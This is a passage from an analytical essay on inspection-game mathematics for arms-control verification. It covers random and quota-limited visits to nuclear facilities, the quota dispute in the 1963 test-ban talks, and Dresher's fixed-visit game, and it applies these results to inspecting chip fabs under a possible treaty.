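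Boyer and colleagues assume that a visit always succeeds if undeclared cylinders are connected that day. The earlier calculation for a 20-week campaign then has a general form. If the violation lasts T days out of the T0 days on which it could take place, the chance that K visits on independently chosen days will detect it is:

1 − (1 − T/T0)^K

In their example, the operator has concealed a fifth of the plant's capacity. That fifth produces 4.08 kilograms of uranium-235 a day, so 75 kilograms take 18.4 days, which they round up to 19. The operator will not cheat during the 14 days of the annual stocktaking, when it knows inspectors are coming, which leaves 351 days. Each random visit has a 19 in 351 chance, or 5.4%, of falling on a day of undeclared production. Twelve visits give just under a 49% chance that at least one does, and 13 give 51%, so the agency needs 13 visits a year to reach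 its goal. Thirteen is also within the range of 10 to 14 that suited the declared cylinders. The agency already visited enrichment plants 17 to 21 times a year, but Boyer and colleagues point out that none of those visits could detect undeclared low-enriched production.

The operator can shorten the violation by devoting more of the plant to it. The paper notes that an operator who used less capacity would be easier to catch, because the work would take longer. The same formula gives the results in the other direction:

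| Share of capacity used | Days to make 75 kg | Chance of detection with 13 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37 | 76% |
| 20% | 19 | 51% |
| 40% | 10 | 31% |
| 100% | 4 | 14% |

Boyer and colleagues thought an operator was unlikely to devote the entire plant to undeclared production. An operator who did so would have to explain several days without declared output, but the table shows how much the 50% figure depends on their judgment.

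In the earlier fab example, a run four times as large in a quarter of the time had the same chance of discovery. When inspectors test a sample of wafers, a larger run is more likely to show up in the sample, which makes up for the smaller number of visits. When inspectors at an enrichment plant check every connection point against a list, a single undeclared cylinder is enough to reveal a run of any size. A larger run is then no easier to find, so the operator can lower the chance of discovery by finishing sooner.

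If a visit during the violation detects it only with probability p, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p·T/T0)^K. At p = 10%, the 13 visits in the Brookhaven example have just under a 7% chance of detecting the undeclared production, instead of 51%.

Random visits help less where a theft stays detectable, as at a reactor's spent-fuel pool. Sanborn and Lu describe a disagreement about such sites. In 1991 Canty and Avenhaus calculated that an inspector who picks four of twelve monthly dates at random will discover a theft sooner, on average, than one who comes at regular intervals. They assumed that the thief fixes the date of the theft before the year begins. The following year Sanborn let the thief wait and see when inspectors come, and found that, for a wide class of strategies, random dates were no better than regular ones. Regular visits are still much worse than random ones where the evidence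 disappears after a few weeks, as at an enrichment plant.

### One campaign or one every year

The 50% figure in the Brookhaven example covers one year and one 19-day campaign. The cumulative detection probability over a longer period depends on whether the operator repeats the campaign.

If the operator makes another 75 kilograms every year and the visits are random each time, the chance of escaping detection is 50% in each year and 3% over five years, so the cumulative detection probability is 97%. If the operator makes the 75 kilograms only once, in the second year of the agreement, the chance of detection in that year is 50%. If nobody notices then and no trace remains, later visits cannot detect it, so the cumulative probability stays at 50% however long the agreement lasts.

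Spreading one campaign over several years does not help the operator, because undeclared cylinders are still connected for the same total number of days. If the operator connects them for a little under four days in each of five years, inspectors will make 65 visits over that time, each with about a 1% chance of falling on a day of violation. The chance that at least one visit does so is again 51%. The expected number of visits during the violation is K·T/T0, and the chance of at least one such visit is roughly 1 − e^(−K·T/T0), which rises only with more visits or more days of violation.

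A longer agreement therefore adds protection only if the operator needs more than one campaign. To detect the 19-day campaign with 90% probability, inspectors would have to visit 42 times a year instead of 13. The drafters of a chip treaty would have to decide how many undeclared chips would do serious harm and how quickly a fab could make them. If a few months' production were enough, they should judge their inspection scheme by its detection probability over those months, because the much higher probability for a decade of continuous cheating would be misleading.

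### Present practice

The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Fuel Fabrication Plants* (2017) describes surprise visits combined with a mailbox as typical for checking deliveries of depleted, natural and low-enriched uranium at fuel plants. The operator normally reports receipts and shipments on the day they occur and keeps new material for an agreed minimum time before using it, so the plant needs storage space. Inspectors tell the operator on arrival which items they have selected. They also check the whole inventory, usually once a year. At plants that handle plutonium or highly enriched uranium, some checks may be monthly.

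Kumakura, of Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center, reports in *Modification of Short Notice Random Inspection approach for LEU fuel handling facility* that Japan uses the method at its low-enriched fuel plants. Kumakura argues that unpredictable visits also deter violations, and uses game theory to ask whether the agency could therefore make fewer of them. Fewer visits would lower the detection probability as the formulas predict. The proposal therefore depends on the smaller risk still deterring the operator, which is harder to establish than the risk itself.

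Large enrichment plants can now make weapons-grade uranium too quickly for visits alone to detect it in time. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) examined a plant four times the size of the one in the Brookhaven example. If the operator rearranged the whole plant to make weapons-grade uranium and had a month's production of low-enriched uranium in stock, it could make enough for 13 bombs in three days, not counting the time needed to change the pipework. With 14 random visits a year, the chance of a visit during a given three-day period is only about 11%. Walker and Goldston (2017), in *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, simulated this kind of misuse and also found that timely detection was difficult.

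Both papers recommend instruments that run without an inspector. *Gas centrifuge enrichment plants inspection frequency and remote monitoring issues*, a study by researchers at Los Alamos and Glasgow, noted that the IAEA had until then relied on equipment that somebody has to operate on the spot. By 2016 the agency had begun to install one of the newer devices, which continuously measures the enrichment of the gas in the main pipes. Others would weigh cylinders and check their contents automatically. Goldston and colleagues point out that the instruments must have extremely low false alarm rates, and that the data from the scales would come through equipment the agency does not fully control. They add that an operator could defeat the system by reporting that part of the plant was off line for maintenance, unless inspectors went to look or had another way to detect changes in the pipework.

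Automatic checks might also let operators ship cylinders without waiting for an inspector, which would remove a drawback of holding times. Cylinders waiting for inspection are a stock of enriched uranium on site, and Goldston and colleagues calculate that the amount of weapons-grade uranium an operator can make in a sudden dash rises in proportion to that stock. A longer holding time therefore improves the odds of finding a falsified cylinder, but it also gives an operator who openly breaks the agreement more enriched uranium to start from.

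All of these schemes assume that inspectors can get in. If they make no visits, K is zero and so is the probability of detection. Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026), a Reuters report from November 2026, describes a case where inspectors could not get in. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel began its bombing campaign on the morning of the planned visit. Seventeen months later, Iran had still not readmitted inspectors to any of the bombed sites, and the agency did not know the new plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

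### Holding times at a chip fab

Random visits are more likely to catch undeclared work at a fab than at the Westinghouse plant, where some assemblies left a day after completion. If a leading-edge wafer takes 120 days to make, it stays in the building that long even if the treaty sets no holding time. With four visits a year on random dates, the chance that at least one falls during that stay is 80%. If the operator starts undeclared wafers over a period of 30 days, the campaign lasts about 150 days and the chance rises to 88%. Faster processing removes most of this advantage. With the 15-day hot lots that Rapidus promises, the same campaign would take 45 days and the chance would be about 41%.

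Finished wafers are the easiest to recognise, but they probably spend the least time on site, because fabs have strong commercial reasons to send them on to testing and packaging within days. If they leave after three days, monthly visits on random dates have about a 9% chance of finding a given finished wafer. A holding time of 14 days would raise that chance to 37%, and one of 30 days to 64%.

At 20,000 to 25,000 wafers a month, the output expected of TSMC's Fab 20, a 14-day rule would require the fab to store roughly 9,000 to 12,000 finished wafers at a time. The delay would add about 12% to a production time of 120 days but nearly double that of a 15-day hot lot, so customers who pay extra for speed would object most. The rule would also leave the operator holding a stock of finished chips, much like the cylinders at an enrichment plant. The alternative is the Swedish approach of sampling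 work in progress, which avoids the delay but requires a test that can identify a half-made wafer.

A mailbox would transfer more easily. The operator could declare each lot when it enters the line, with its design, customer and planned completion date, and record every split, scrapped wafer and shipment. Inspectors who counted every box would have a high chance of finding an undeclared lot, just as they would an extra cylinder at an enrichment plant. A lot with a false entry would pass the count, and only a test on the wafers could reveal the falsehood, so a sensible operator would falsify the entry rather than omit it. The mailbox would still help, because the operator would have to commit to a particular lie weeks before learning which lots the inspectors wanted, and could not change it afterwards.

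The count would be harder than at Westinghouse, where the plant had 160 assemblies in stock and inspectors found discrepancies with innocent causes. A large fab might hold 3,200 to 4,000 lots, at least 20 times as many, and most of them would be moving between machines while the inspectors counted. Each mismatch would need an explanation from the fab's records.

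## Spent-fuel stores: a few large inspections or many small ones

Unlike wafers or fresh fuel assemblies, spent reactor fuel stays on site in sealed casks for years, and a broken seal stays broken. Inspectors who check every seal once a year will therefore eventually find a violation. How soon they find it depends on their visits in between, and on whether they check many seals on one trip or a few on each of several trips.

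In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) compared a few large inspections with many small ones for stores beside European power reactors, which the IAEA and the European Atomic Energy Community both inspect. Such a store holds 80 to 190 casks with 19 fuel elements in each. One element contains about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount at which the IAEA cannot rule out that a bomb could be made, so an operator could divert that much by opening only one cask. Inspectors can make interim visits at the end of March, June and September, and they check everything at the end of the year. The model assumes that the year-end check always detects a diversion.

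If one of 100 casks has a broken seal, checking 84 at random gives a detection probability, p, of 84% and a miss probability, m, of 16%. The model has no false alarms because an intact seal does not look broken.

### Measuring the delay

Cumulative detection probability is the same for every inspection plan here, because the full check raises it to 100% whether inspectors make three interim visits or none. The plans differ in *expected detection time*, the average time between the start of a violation and its discovery. Avenhaus and Canty also chose this measure over detection probability in *Interim Inspection* (1996). They argued that interim visits use so much travel money and staff time that inspectors should look for the schedule that gives the earliest discovery for a given effort. The measure also fits the IAEA's formal objective of deterring diversion "by the risk of early detection".

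Suppose the operator breaks a seal on 1 January and inspectors make one interim visit, at the end of March. They discover the violation after three months with probability 1 − m, and otherwise after twelve. The expected detection time is 3(1 − m) + 12m, or 3 + 9m months. With 84 seals checked, that is about 4.4 months. An operator who guessed that inspectors were coming in March would break the seal later.

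### How each side chooses its dates

The operator wants a long delay before a violation is detected and the inspectorate wants a short one, and each must choose without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the delay in months when there is a single interim visit that always detects a violation already under way. An operator who starts on a visit date waits until the inspectors have left, so they find nothing on that visit.

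| Violation starts | Visit in March | Visit in June | Visit in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| End of March | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| End of June | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| End of September | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If inspectors always came in June, a violation could last six months if the operator started it on 1 January or at the end of June. Inspectors do slightly better by drawing the date at random, with a chance of one third for March, one half for June and one sixth for September. A violation that starts on 1 January then lasts 3 × 1/3 + 6 × 1/2 + 9 × 1/6 = 5.5 months on average, and starting at the end of March or June gives the same average. Starting at the end of September gives only three months, so the operator never starts then.

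The operator has to be unpredictable too, because inspectors who knew the starting date would come at the next opportunity. Its best plan is to start on 1 January with probability one third, at the end of March with probability one sixth, and at the end of June with probability one half. The average delay is then 5.5 months whichever date the inspectors choose, and neither side can do better by changing only its own plan. Keeping the visit date secret shortens the average delay by about two weeks.

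When inspectors can miss a violation, the operator has more reason to start early, because a violation that begins in January and goes undetected at the interim visit lasts the whole year. The inspectorate should therefore visit earlier. If it checks 84 seals, it should come in March about 40% of the time, in June about 60%, and almost never in September.

### One visit, two or three

Avenhaus and Krieger set a target of two quarters for the expected detection time and asked how many of the 100 seals inspectors must check to reach it. They allowed five minutes per seal.

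| Interim visits | Highest miss probability allowed | Seals per visit | Seals in total | Checking time per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 84 | 84 | 7 h |
| 2 | 50% | 50 | 100 | 4 h 10 min |
| 3 | 54% | 46 | 138 | 3 h 50 min |

The total rises partly because each visit draws a fresh sample. Two random samples of 50 seals have about 25 in common, so the two visits cover only about 75 different casks. Only the total number of tests mattered when inspectors sampled a few dozen wafers in a huge fab, but that rule fails when they sample half the population.

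The third visit also comes too late to help much. If a violation starts on 1 January and would go undiscovered for twelve months without interim visits, checking 46 seals at each visit cuts the average delay by 4.1 months in March, 1.5 months in June and 0.4 months (about twelve days) in September. The September visit helps only if both earlier visits missed the violation, and even then it brings discovery forward by just three months. Adding it therefore lets inspectors reduce the sample at each visit only from 50 seals to 46.

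Each trip also adds overhead for travel and accommodation, but this doesn't change the ranking in this example because a single visit requires the fewest trips and the fewest checks. Avenhaus and Krieger add that overnight stays could change the result if inspectors could finish 46 seals in a day but not 84. But they also estimate that inspectors may have only two or three hours to check seals during a one-day visit. At that pace, a lone inspector needs three or four days for 84 seals and two days for 46, so three visits take six days in all, still longer than the single visit.

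They also concede that the IAEA plans differently. Its member states agree on visit frequencies and procedures, and the agency keeps the miss probability fixed regardless of the number of visits. If inspectors always check 50 seals, the expected detection time is eight months with one visit, six months with two and 5.6 months with three.

The single visit looks best partly because the average delay hides how much delays vary. Suppose inspectors check 50 seals in March and 50 in June. A violation that starts on 1 January has a 50% chance of lasting three months, a 25% chance of lasting six and a 25% chance of lasting the whole year. One that starts at the end of June lasts exactly six months. Both average six months, but an operator who needs five months to turn the plutonium into a weapon would start at the end of June and be sure of finishing. The plan with one visit has almost the same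 gap. With three visits of 46 seals, the operator's chance of finishing is 54% whether it starts in January, March or June. Only the September visit closes the gap, though it hardly changes the average.

Expected detection time is therefore a poor guide when the violation has a deadline, as diversion for a bomb does. For such cases, Avenhaus and Krieger analyse "critical time" games, in which the inspectorate succeeds only if it detects the violation before the deadline. Designers can also look at how detection probability changes over time, as Jarman and Smith (2016) did in *Combining Inspection and Unattended Monitoring* to compare sampling with automatic instruments.

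The six-month target is also more lenient than the IAEA's own timeliness goal of three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel. To bring the average down to three months with these dates, inspectors would have to check all 100 seals at the end of every quarter.

### When smaller samples save work

Splitting the work can also reduce the number of checks. Avenhaus and Krieger's second example changes two assumptions. Inspectors can come on any date, and the operator has to falsify three items out of 100 instead of one. If inspectors make K interim visits during a year of length L, each with detection probability p, the best they can achieve is an expected detection time of

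L / (1 + K·p)

The visits should be equally spaced, with a longer gap before the full check, because the full check never misses. With four visits and p = 78%, inspectors come every 2.3 months, and the last visit is 2.9 months before the full check at the end of the year. The operator then gets the same average delay before detection, 2.9 months, whether it starts on 1 January or straight after any visit. The inspectorate can therefore announce the dates, which agrees with Sanborn's result for a thief who waits to see when inspectors come.

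Only K·p appears in the formula. With one broken seal among 100, p is proportional to the sample, so inspectors would have to check about 314 seals a year to reach 2.9 months, however they divided them. With three falsified items, doubling the sample less than doubles p. A sample of 18 has a 45% chance of including at least one of the three, and a sample of 40 has a 79% chance. Smaller samples are then better value for each item checked, and the total falls as the number of visits rises:

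| Interim visits | Highest miss probability allowed | Items per visit | Items in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22% | 40 | 160 |
| 5 | 37% | 28 | 140 |
| 6 | 48% | 22 | 132 |
| 7 | 55% | 18 | 126 |

The best number of visits depends on how much inspector time each trip takes. A fifth visit saves 20 checks, a sixth saves eight and a seventh saves six. At five minutes per check, a fifth visit is worthwhile only if the trip takes less than 100 minutes of an inspector's time, and a trip to a nuclear site will almost always take more. Four visits would be the practical choice. Three would not be enough, since even perfect visits would leave an average delay of three months.

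A fab is closer to this second example, because an undeclared run would usually fill many wafers. But no year-end check can find everything there, since most of the year's wafers have left. If the violation continues and each visit has a detection probability p, inspectors need 1/p visits on average to find it. An operator who starts just after a visit can then expect to go undiscovered for the interval between visits divided by p. Take the earlier fab example, in which each wafer tested has a 0.5% chance of exposing the run, and suppose inspectors test 84 wafers a year:

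| Visits per year | Wafers per visit | Chance per visit (p) | Expected detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 34% | 35 months |
| 4 | 21 | 10% | 30 months |
| 12 | 7 | 3.4% | 29 months |

Going from one visit a year to four brings discovery forward by five months, but going from four to twelve brings it forward by only one more month. For a persistent violation, monthly visits are therefore hardly worth the extra travel unless they also increase the number of wafers tested.

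### What an operator gains by watching

In the single-visit examples, the operator fixed its starting date in advance. Most operators can do better because they will notice when inspectors visit. Suppose the operator knows that only one interim visit is due. It can start on 1 January, or wait until the inspectors have left, after which there will be no inspection until the end of the year.

Avenhaus and Krieger calculate that with one interim visit and 84 seals checked, the expected detection time is six months against an operator who commits in advance and about 6.5 months against one who watches. To get back to six months, inspectors would have to check all 100 seals, and their best date would be the end of June. Watching gives the operator an advantage at every miss probability below one half, including zero, where it raises the expected detection time from 5.5 months to six. The advantage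 disappears at one half. When most visits fail, the operator does best by starting on 1 January.

For two interim visits, Avenhaus and Krieger report that whether the operator watches for visits makes no difference if inspectors never miss a violation, but that watching lengthens the delay before detection when the probability of a miss is between zero and one half. They attribute this to the operator knowing that a visit has taken place, while an inspectorate that finds nothing cannot tell whether there was no violation or it missed one.

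The explanation is plausible, but their own formulas for two visits give the opposite result. At a miss probability of 25%, the expected detection time is 4.85 months for the watching operator and 4.92 months for the one that commits. This seems to be because the model lets the watching operator start only on 1 January or immediately after a visit, while the other may start at the end of any quarter. If the watching operator could also start at the end of any quarter, it would never do worse than the other, since it could ignore what it saw. At 25%, though, it would gain half a day at most. The advantage of watching is therefore well supported for one visit a year and negligible for two in this store.

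Inspectors could remove the advantage by checking without the operator noticing, for example with remote instruments. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect inspection games over time*, analysed such "silent" inspections, in which the operator learns of an inspection only if it raises a false alarm. Inspectors who must enter a building and handle seals or wafers cannot work silently.

### When violating does not pay

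An early discovery matters to the operator only if it makes the violation unprofitable. Suppose an undiscovered violation brings the operator a gain g for each month it lasts, and discovery costs it a one-off loss b. An operator who complies gains and loses nothing. The average result of violating is then g times the expected detection time, minus b, which is negative whenever

expected detection time < b / g

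The ratio b/g is the number of months of gains that one discovery cancels. If it is eight, a plan with an expected detection time of six months deters the operator. If it is four, the same plan does not, because the operator does better on average by violating, even though the year-end check is certain to expose the violation.

At the spent-fuel store, the year-end check is enough to deter the operator if b/g is more than twelve months. With perfect visits and an operator that commits in advance, one interim visit cuts the expected detection time to 5.5 months, two visits cut it to 4 months, and three visits cut it to 3 months. If b/g is below three months, no number of visits on the quarterly dates will deter the operator, and only heavier penalties or smaller gains could. The condition assumes that the operator cares only about the average detection time and that its gains grow steadily.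 Steady gains are a reasonable assumption for a fab that makes undeclared chips every week, but a state that needs one bomb gains little until the bomb is finished.

Avenhaus and Krieger warn that in many applications b and g "can be estimated only very roughly or not at all". In Iraq in late 1990, for example, a government that already expected a war may have had little more to lose by being caught. Because b and g are so hard to estimate, their main calculations assume a violation and minimise the time to discovery, which requires only the miss probabilities and the number of visits.

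That approach still helps with deterrence. In the example with one perfect visit, the random draw between March, June and September gives the shortest delay the inspectorate can guarantee. If any timing of a single visit can deter the operator, this one will. Because the draw does not depend on b or g, the inspectorate can use it without knowing which kind of operator it faces. It does need an estimate of b/g to decide how many visits and seals are enough.

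Setting a required detection probability for a single state amounts to making an assumption about that state's gains and losses. The IAEA has to set it for many states at once, and Avenhaus and Krieger point out that this no longer works when states have different incentives, since a level that deters one may not deter another. Agency administrators wanted to use such a figure anyway, and the American statistician Carl Bennett commented that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

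## The 1963 test-ban dispute: operators who can count the visits left

Inspected states usually want to limit the number of visits, because each one lets foreigners look around. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Such a limit also helps an operator who wants to cheat, because once inspectors have used their quota, the operator knows that nobody will come until the next quota period. British and American leaders discussed this problem in 1963, while negotiating with the Soviet Union over a ban on all nuclear tests. A mathematician at RAND, an American research institute, had already worked out how inspectors should use a fixed number of visits.

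### Seven visits or three

Seismometers record both underground explosions and earthquakes. According to an internal history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968), the United States thought the instruments could not distinguish the two in a significant number of cases, so it wanted inspectors to visit some of the suspicious sites each year. The Soviet Union replied that each country's own instruments were enough.

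In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet side withdrew its offer in November 1961 and returned to two or three after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. By then the Americans had also lowered their figure, from between 12 and 20 to between eight and ten, according to Kennedy (1963) in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four. Dean denied it and pointed out that the conversations had been informal and without an interpreter, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official account of the talks. The American figure was seven by February 1963, and on 1 April the United States and Britain formally proposed seven inspections a year.

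In *Proving the Negative*, a commentary on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements, Daley (2026) argues that each figure was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides did know roughly how likely each number of visits was to catch a test. In *Letter from Macmillan to President Kennedy, March 16* (1963), the British prime minister assumed about 25 unidentified seismic events a year in the Soviet Union and put the chance of catching a single secret test at nearly one in four with seven visits, one in five with five and one in nine with three. The exact shares of 25 are 28%, 20% and 12%. He added that a series of tests would be easier to catch. If five of the 25 events were tests, seven random visits would include at least one of them 84% of the time, and three visits would do so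 50% of the time.

According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, started from about 60 suspicious events a year and thought six visits, or eight to ten, would be enough to prevent a significant test. Eight random visits among 60 events have only a 13% chance of including one particular test, so his confidence must have rested on the Soviets needing several tests or on inspectors choosing better than at random. John McCone, the head of the CIA, disagreed because he thought the Soviets could carry out a useful series of tests undetected by spreading it over several locations. In 1965 the American military chiefs added that nobody would have a reason to request a visit for a test the instruments had missed.

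Macmillan also saw that under an annual quota, the Soviets might save their tests for the end of the year, when the West would have "exhausted our right of inspection". He thought negotiators could get round this by letting inspectors carry unused visits into the next year. Kennedy liked the idea, and said in *Message From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan* that he could accept either that or a quota covering several years.

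The two leaders proposed the multi-year quota to Khrushchev in a joint letter, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). The letter gives no total, but a press report, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, said the figure was believed to be 30 visits over seven years. On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections, and the treaty signed in August did not cover underground tests. Two years later the American arms control agency judged that three visits would detect as much as seven would have in 1963, because detection techniques had improved.

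### A game with a fixed number of visits

Melvin Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) studies an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items in a sequence. Its two examples are seismic events under a test ban and goods coming off an assembly line under an agreement limiting military production. The second example resembles inspecting a chip factory under a treaty that caps the number of visits.

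The game has n periods, and the inspectorate has m visits, with m smaller than n. The operator may violate at most once. In each period, the inspectorate decides whether to visit and the operator decides whether to violate, without knowing each other's choice. The operator then learns whether a visit took place. A visit always exposes a violation in the same period but cannot detect an earlier one. The operator's payoff is 1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one, and 0 for compliance. The inspectorate tries to minimize the operator's average payoff.

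With two periods and one visit, everything depends on the first period:

| Operator's gain | Operator complies in period 1 | Operator violates in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors come in period 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Inspectors wait for period 2 | 0 | 1 |

The top-left entry is 1 because the operator can count visits. Once inspectors have come in period 1 and found nothing, the operator knows that no more will come and can violate safely in period 2. The entry below it is 0 because an operator who saw no visit in period 1 knows that inspectors will come in period 2, and so complies.

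Let x be the probability that inspectors come in period 1. An operator who complies in period 1 gains x on average, and one who violates gains −x + (1 − x) = 1 − 2x. The inspectorate minimizes the larger of the two by making them equal, which gives x = 1/3 and an average gain of 1/3 for the operator, whichever it chooses. The operator also has to hide its intentions, so it violates in period 1 with probability 1/3. Under these plans, a violation succeeds with probability 4/9, inspectors expose one with probability 1/9, and the operator complies throughout with probability 4/9.

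Choosing between the two periods by coin toss (x = 1/2) would be a mistake for the inspectorate, because the operator could wait and half the time find the visit already used. The inspectorate does better to favor saving its visit for the second period.

Longer games reduce to shorter ones. In each period the players face a two-by-two table like the one above, filled in with the values of the games that could follow. Working upwards from the small games gives the general value, which Dresher proved and von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extended:

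operator's gain = choose(n − 1, m) / [choose(n, 0) + choose(n, 1) + … + choose(n, m)]

For two periods and one visit this is 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3, as before. The inspectorate should visit in the current period with probability

[choose(n − 1, 0) + … + choose(n − 1, m − 1)] / [choose(n, 0) + … + choose(n, m)]

where n and m count the periods and visits that remain.

The operator's gain equals the chance that inspectors use their last visit before the last period, because against the best schedule an operator does as well by waiting for the quota to run out as by any other plan. If Macmillan's 25 events are the periods, that chance is 77% with three visits a year and 48% with seven. The real dispute doesn't fit this model exactly, because nobody knew in advance how many earthquakes there would be each year, but the Soviets would always have known how many visits were left.

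### Four visits in twelve months

Suppose a treaty allows four visits to a fab each year, at most one a month, and the inspectorate picks the months at random so that every set of four is equally likely. Suppose also, for now, that a visit always exposes a violation under way that month.

An operator who must violate in exactly one month faces a 4/12 chance of discovery, however it times the violation. The year is like a shuffled deck of twelve cards, four of them marked to represent inspections, with one card turned over each month. The operator sees each card and must at some point say "next", betting that the next card is unmarked. Because the cards still face down are in random order, the next card is exactly as likely to be marked as the bottom one. Any rule for when to say "next" therefore gives the same chance of discovery as betting on the bottom card, which is marked with probability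 4/12.

Counting the visits so far does change the odds for a particular year. If four of the twelve months are drawn at random for visits, an operator visited in each of the first three months faces only a 1/9 chance of a visit in April, while one that has had no visits faces 4/9. The average chance is still one third, and an operator that keeps waiting for better odds may reach December with a visit certain.

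If the operator is free to comply all year instead, waiting gives it a large advantage. It complies until inspectors have made their fourth and last visit. In two years out of three, that happens before December, and the operator can then violate without risk. In the other years, a visit is still outstanding when December begins, so the operator complies and tries again the next year. Inspectors never catch it, although any visit would have exposed a violation under way.

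The window after the fourth visit is often short, which matters for a fab:

| Clear months needed before the year ends | Years in which four random visits leave them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 14% |

To finish a 120-day batch and remove it before inspectors can return in January, an operator needs about four months without inspections. The chance of such a gap is only 14% in any one year, but the chance of at least one in ten years is 78%. The 15-day hot lots that Rapidus promises would fit into the inspection-free period in two years out of three. If the treaty sets one quota for a whole country, no fab there can be inspected between the last visit and January.

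### Saving visits for later

The formulas above give a better schedule for the same four visits. In January the inspectorate should visit with probability 29% instead of 33%. It should hold back more as it uses up its visits, so that with one visit and two months left, it visits in the first month only one time in three. With this schedule, the quota runs out before December in 42% of years instead of 67%.

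Heavier penalties make it more worthwhile to save visits. If the operator loses b instead of 1 when discovered, each term choose(n, i) in the denominator of the first formula is multiplied by b^(m − i). With four visits a year, the operator's average gain falls to 6% at b = 5 and to 1% at b = 10, where the inspectorate should visit in January only 9% of the time. The gain never reaches zero while there are fewer visits than months, because the quota can always run out early.

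Von Stengel also lets the operator violate several times, with a different reward for each success. The best inspection schedule does not depend on how many violations the operator plans or what each is worth, so inspectors can use it even though they never learn what happened in the months they didn't visit. If an operator needs three undeclared months before it has enough chips to matter, and the first two are worth nothing to it, its average gain from a year with four visits is 16%, compared with 42% if one month is enough.

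That result holds only if the penalty is proportional to the reward at stake, which means an operator caught in the first month, when the reward is zero, faces no penalty. A real government would probably face the full penalty at any stage, so its gain would be lower than 16%.

### Keeping the operator uncertain

The simplest way to stop an operator from counting visits is to drop the quota and give each month an independent one-in-three chance of a visit. The average is still four visits a year, but a visit in November does not change the chance of one in December. An operator that would lose more than twice as much if caught as it would gain by cheating undetected does better to comply every month. Under a fixed quota, the same operator would still gain by waiting until the visits ran out and then cheating.

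The disadvantage for the inspected state is that it can no longer be sure how many visits to expect. It would receive exactly four in only 24% of years, seven or more in about 7%, and none in just under 1%. A year with no visits would also be awkward for the inspectorate. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix an overall frequency and use a public randomising device. The device would have to prove that the inspectorate had kept to the agreed odds without revealing the result before the inspectors arrived.

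A high cap on monthly draws would remove most of the state's uncertainty while barely reducing detection. If the treaty allows at most seven visits a year, the number the Americans wanted in 1963, the cap is reached before December in only 4% of years, and the average stays just below four visits a year. The inspected state accepts a higher maximum, but it rarely reaches a point where it knows that no visits are left that year.

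A reserve visit keeps the quota but makes it harder to exhaust. Suppose inspectors have four ordinary visits and a fifth that they may use only after the fourth, in a randomly chosen month of those remaining. An operator that cheats only when it is certain no visits remain can then do so in December in 27% of years instead of 67%. The inspectorate uses the reserve in two years out of three, so the average rises to 4.7 visits a year.

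Macmillan had something similar in mind when he mentioned "bisques" to Kennedy. The term probably came from croquet, where a bisque is a free turn that a weaker player may take at any time. If inspectors may also carry an unused visit into the following year, an operator who reaches December with one visit left can't be sure it will come that month.

| Arrangement | Visits a year | Years in which the operator knows December is safe |
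|---|---|---|
| Four visits, all sets of months equally likely | 4 | 67% |
| Four visits on Dresher's schedule | 4 | 42% |
| Four random visits and a reserve | 4 or 5, average 4.7 | 27% |
| Monthly draw at one in three, at most seven visits | 0 to 7, average 4.0 | 4% |
| Monthly draw at one in three, no cap | 0 to 12, average 4 | 0% |

The treaty could also hide the date on which the quota ends by replacing the January renewal with a monthly lottery that has a one-in-twelve chance of renewing the quota. This requires no extra visits, but it deters only violations that last a large part of a year. After the fourth visit, the operator still has an 11-in-12 chance that inspectors will not be allowed to come in the following month, and a four-month run has a 71% chance of finishing before the renewal.

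Pooling visits over many years, as Kennedy and Macmillan proposed, leaves the operator far fewer safe months than annual quotas do. Ten annual quotas of four visits leave an average of 1.6 safe months a year, or 16 in a decade. A single quota of 40 visits, drawn at random over the decade, leaves about two, all at the end. The inspected state bears the risk that many visits will fall in one year, so Macmillan also suggested a limit for any single year. A low limit would bring back the problem, because an operator who had reached it would know that no more visits were coming that year.

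In July 1965 the American arms control agency proposed a scheme with no inspection quota. Any party could ask about a suspicious event, demand an inspection if the answer did not satisfy it, and leave the treaty if the other side refused. Without a quota, an operator can't use up the other side's inspections. But the only response to a refusal is to leave the treaty, which governments would hesitate to do over one doubtful event.

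If inspectors spend their visits on suspicious events, an operator may also try to make them waste the quota. Dresher warned that an inspected party might tamper with the population from which inspectors draw their sample. A fab's operator could leave harmless discrepancies in its records early in the year so that inspectors use up their visits on them. Inspectors can protect at least some of their visits by choosing the dates at random.

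### When visits can miss

In Dresher's model, inspectors always recognise a violation that occurs during a visit. Von Stengel notes that Rinderle later solved the game with missed violations and false alarms, and Avenhaus and Krieger include versions of it in their book. In the two-period case, with the same payoffs and a detection probability of p per visit, a violation during a visit is worth (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p to the violator on average.

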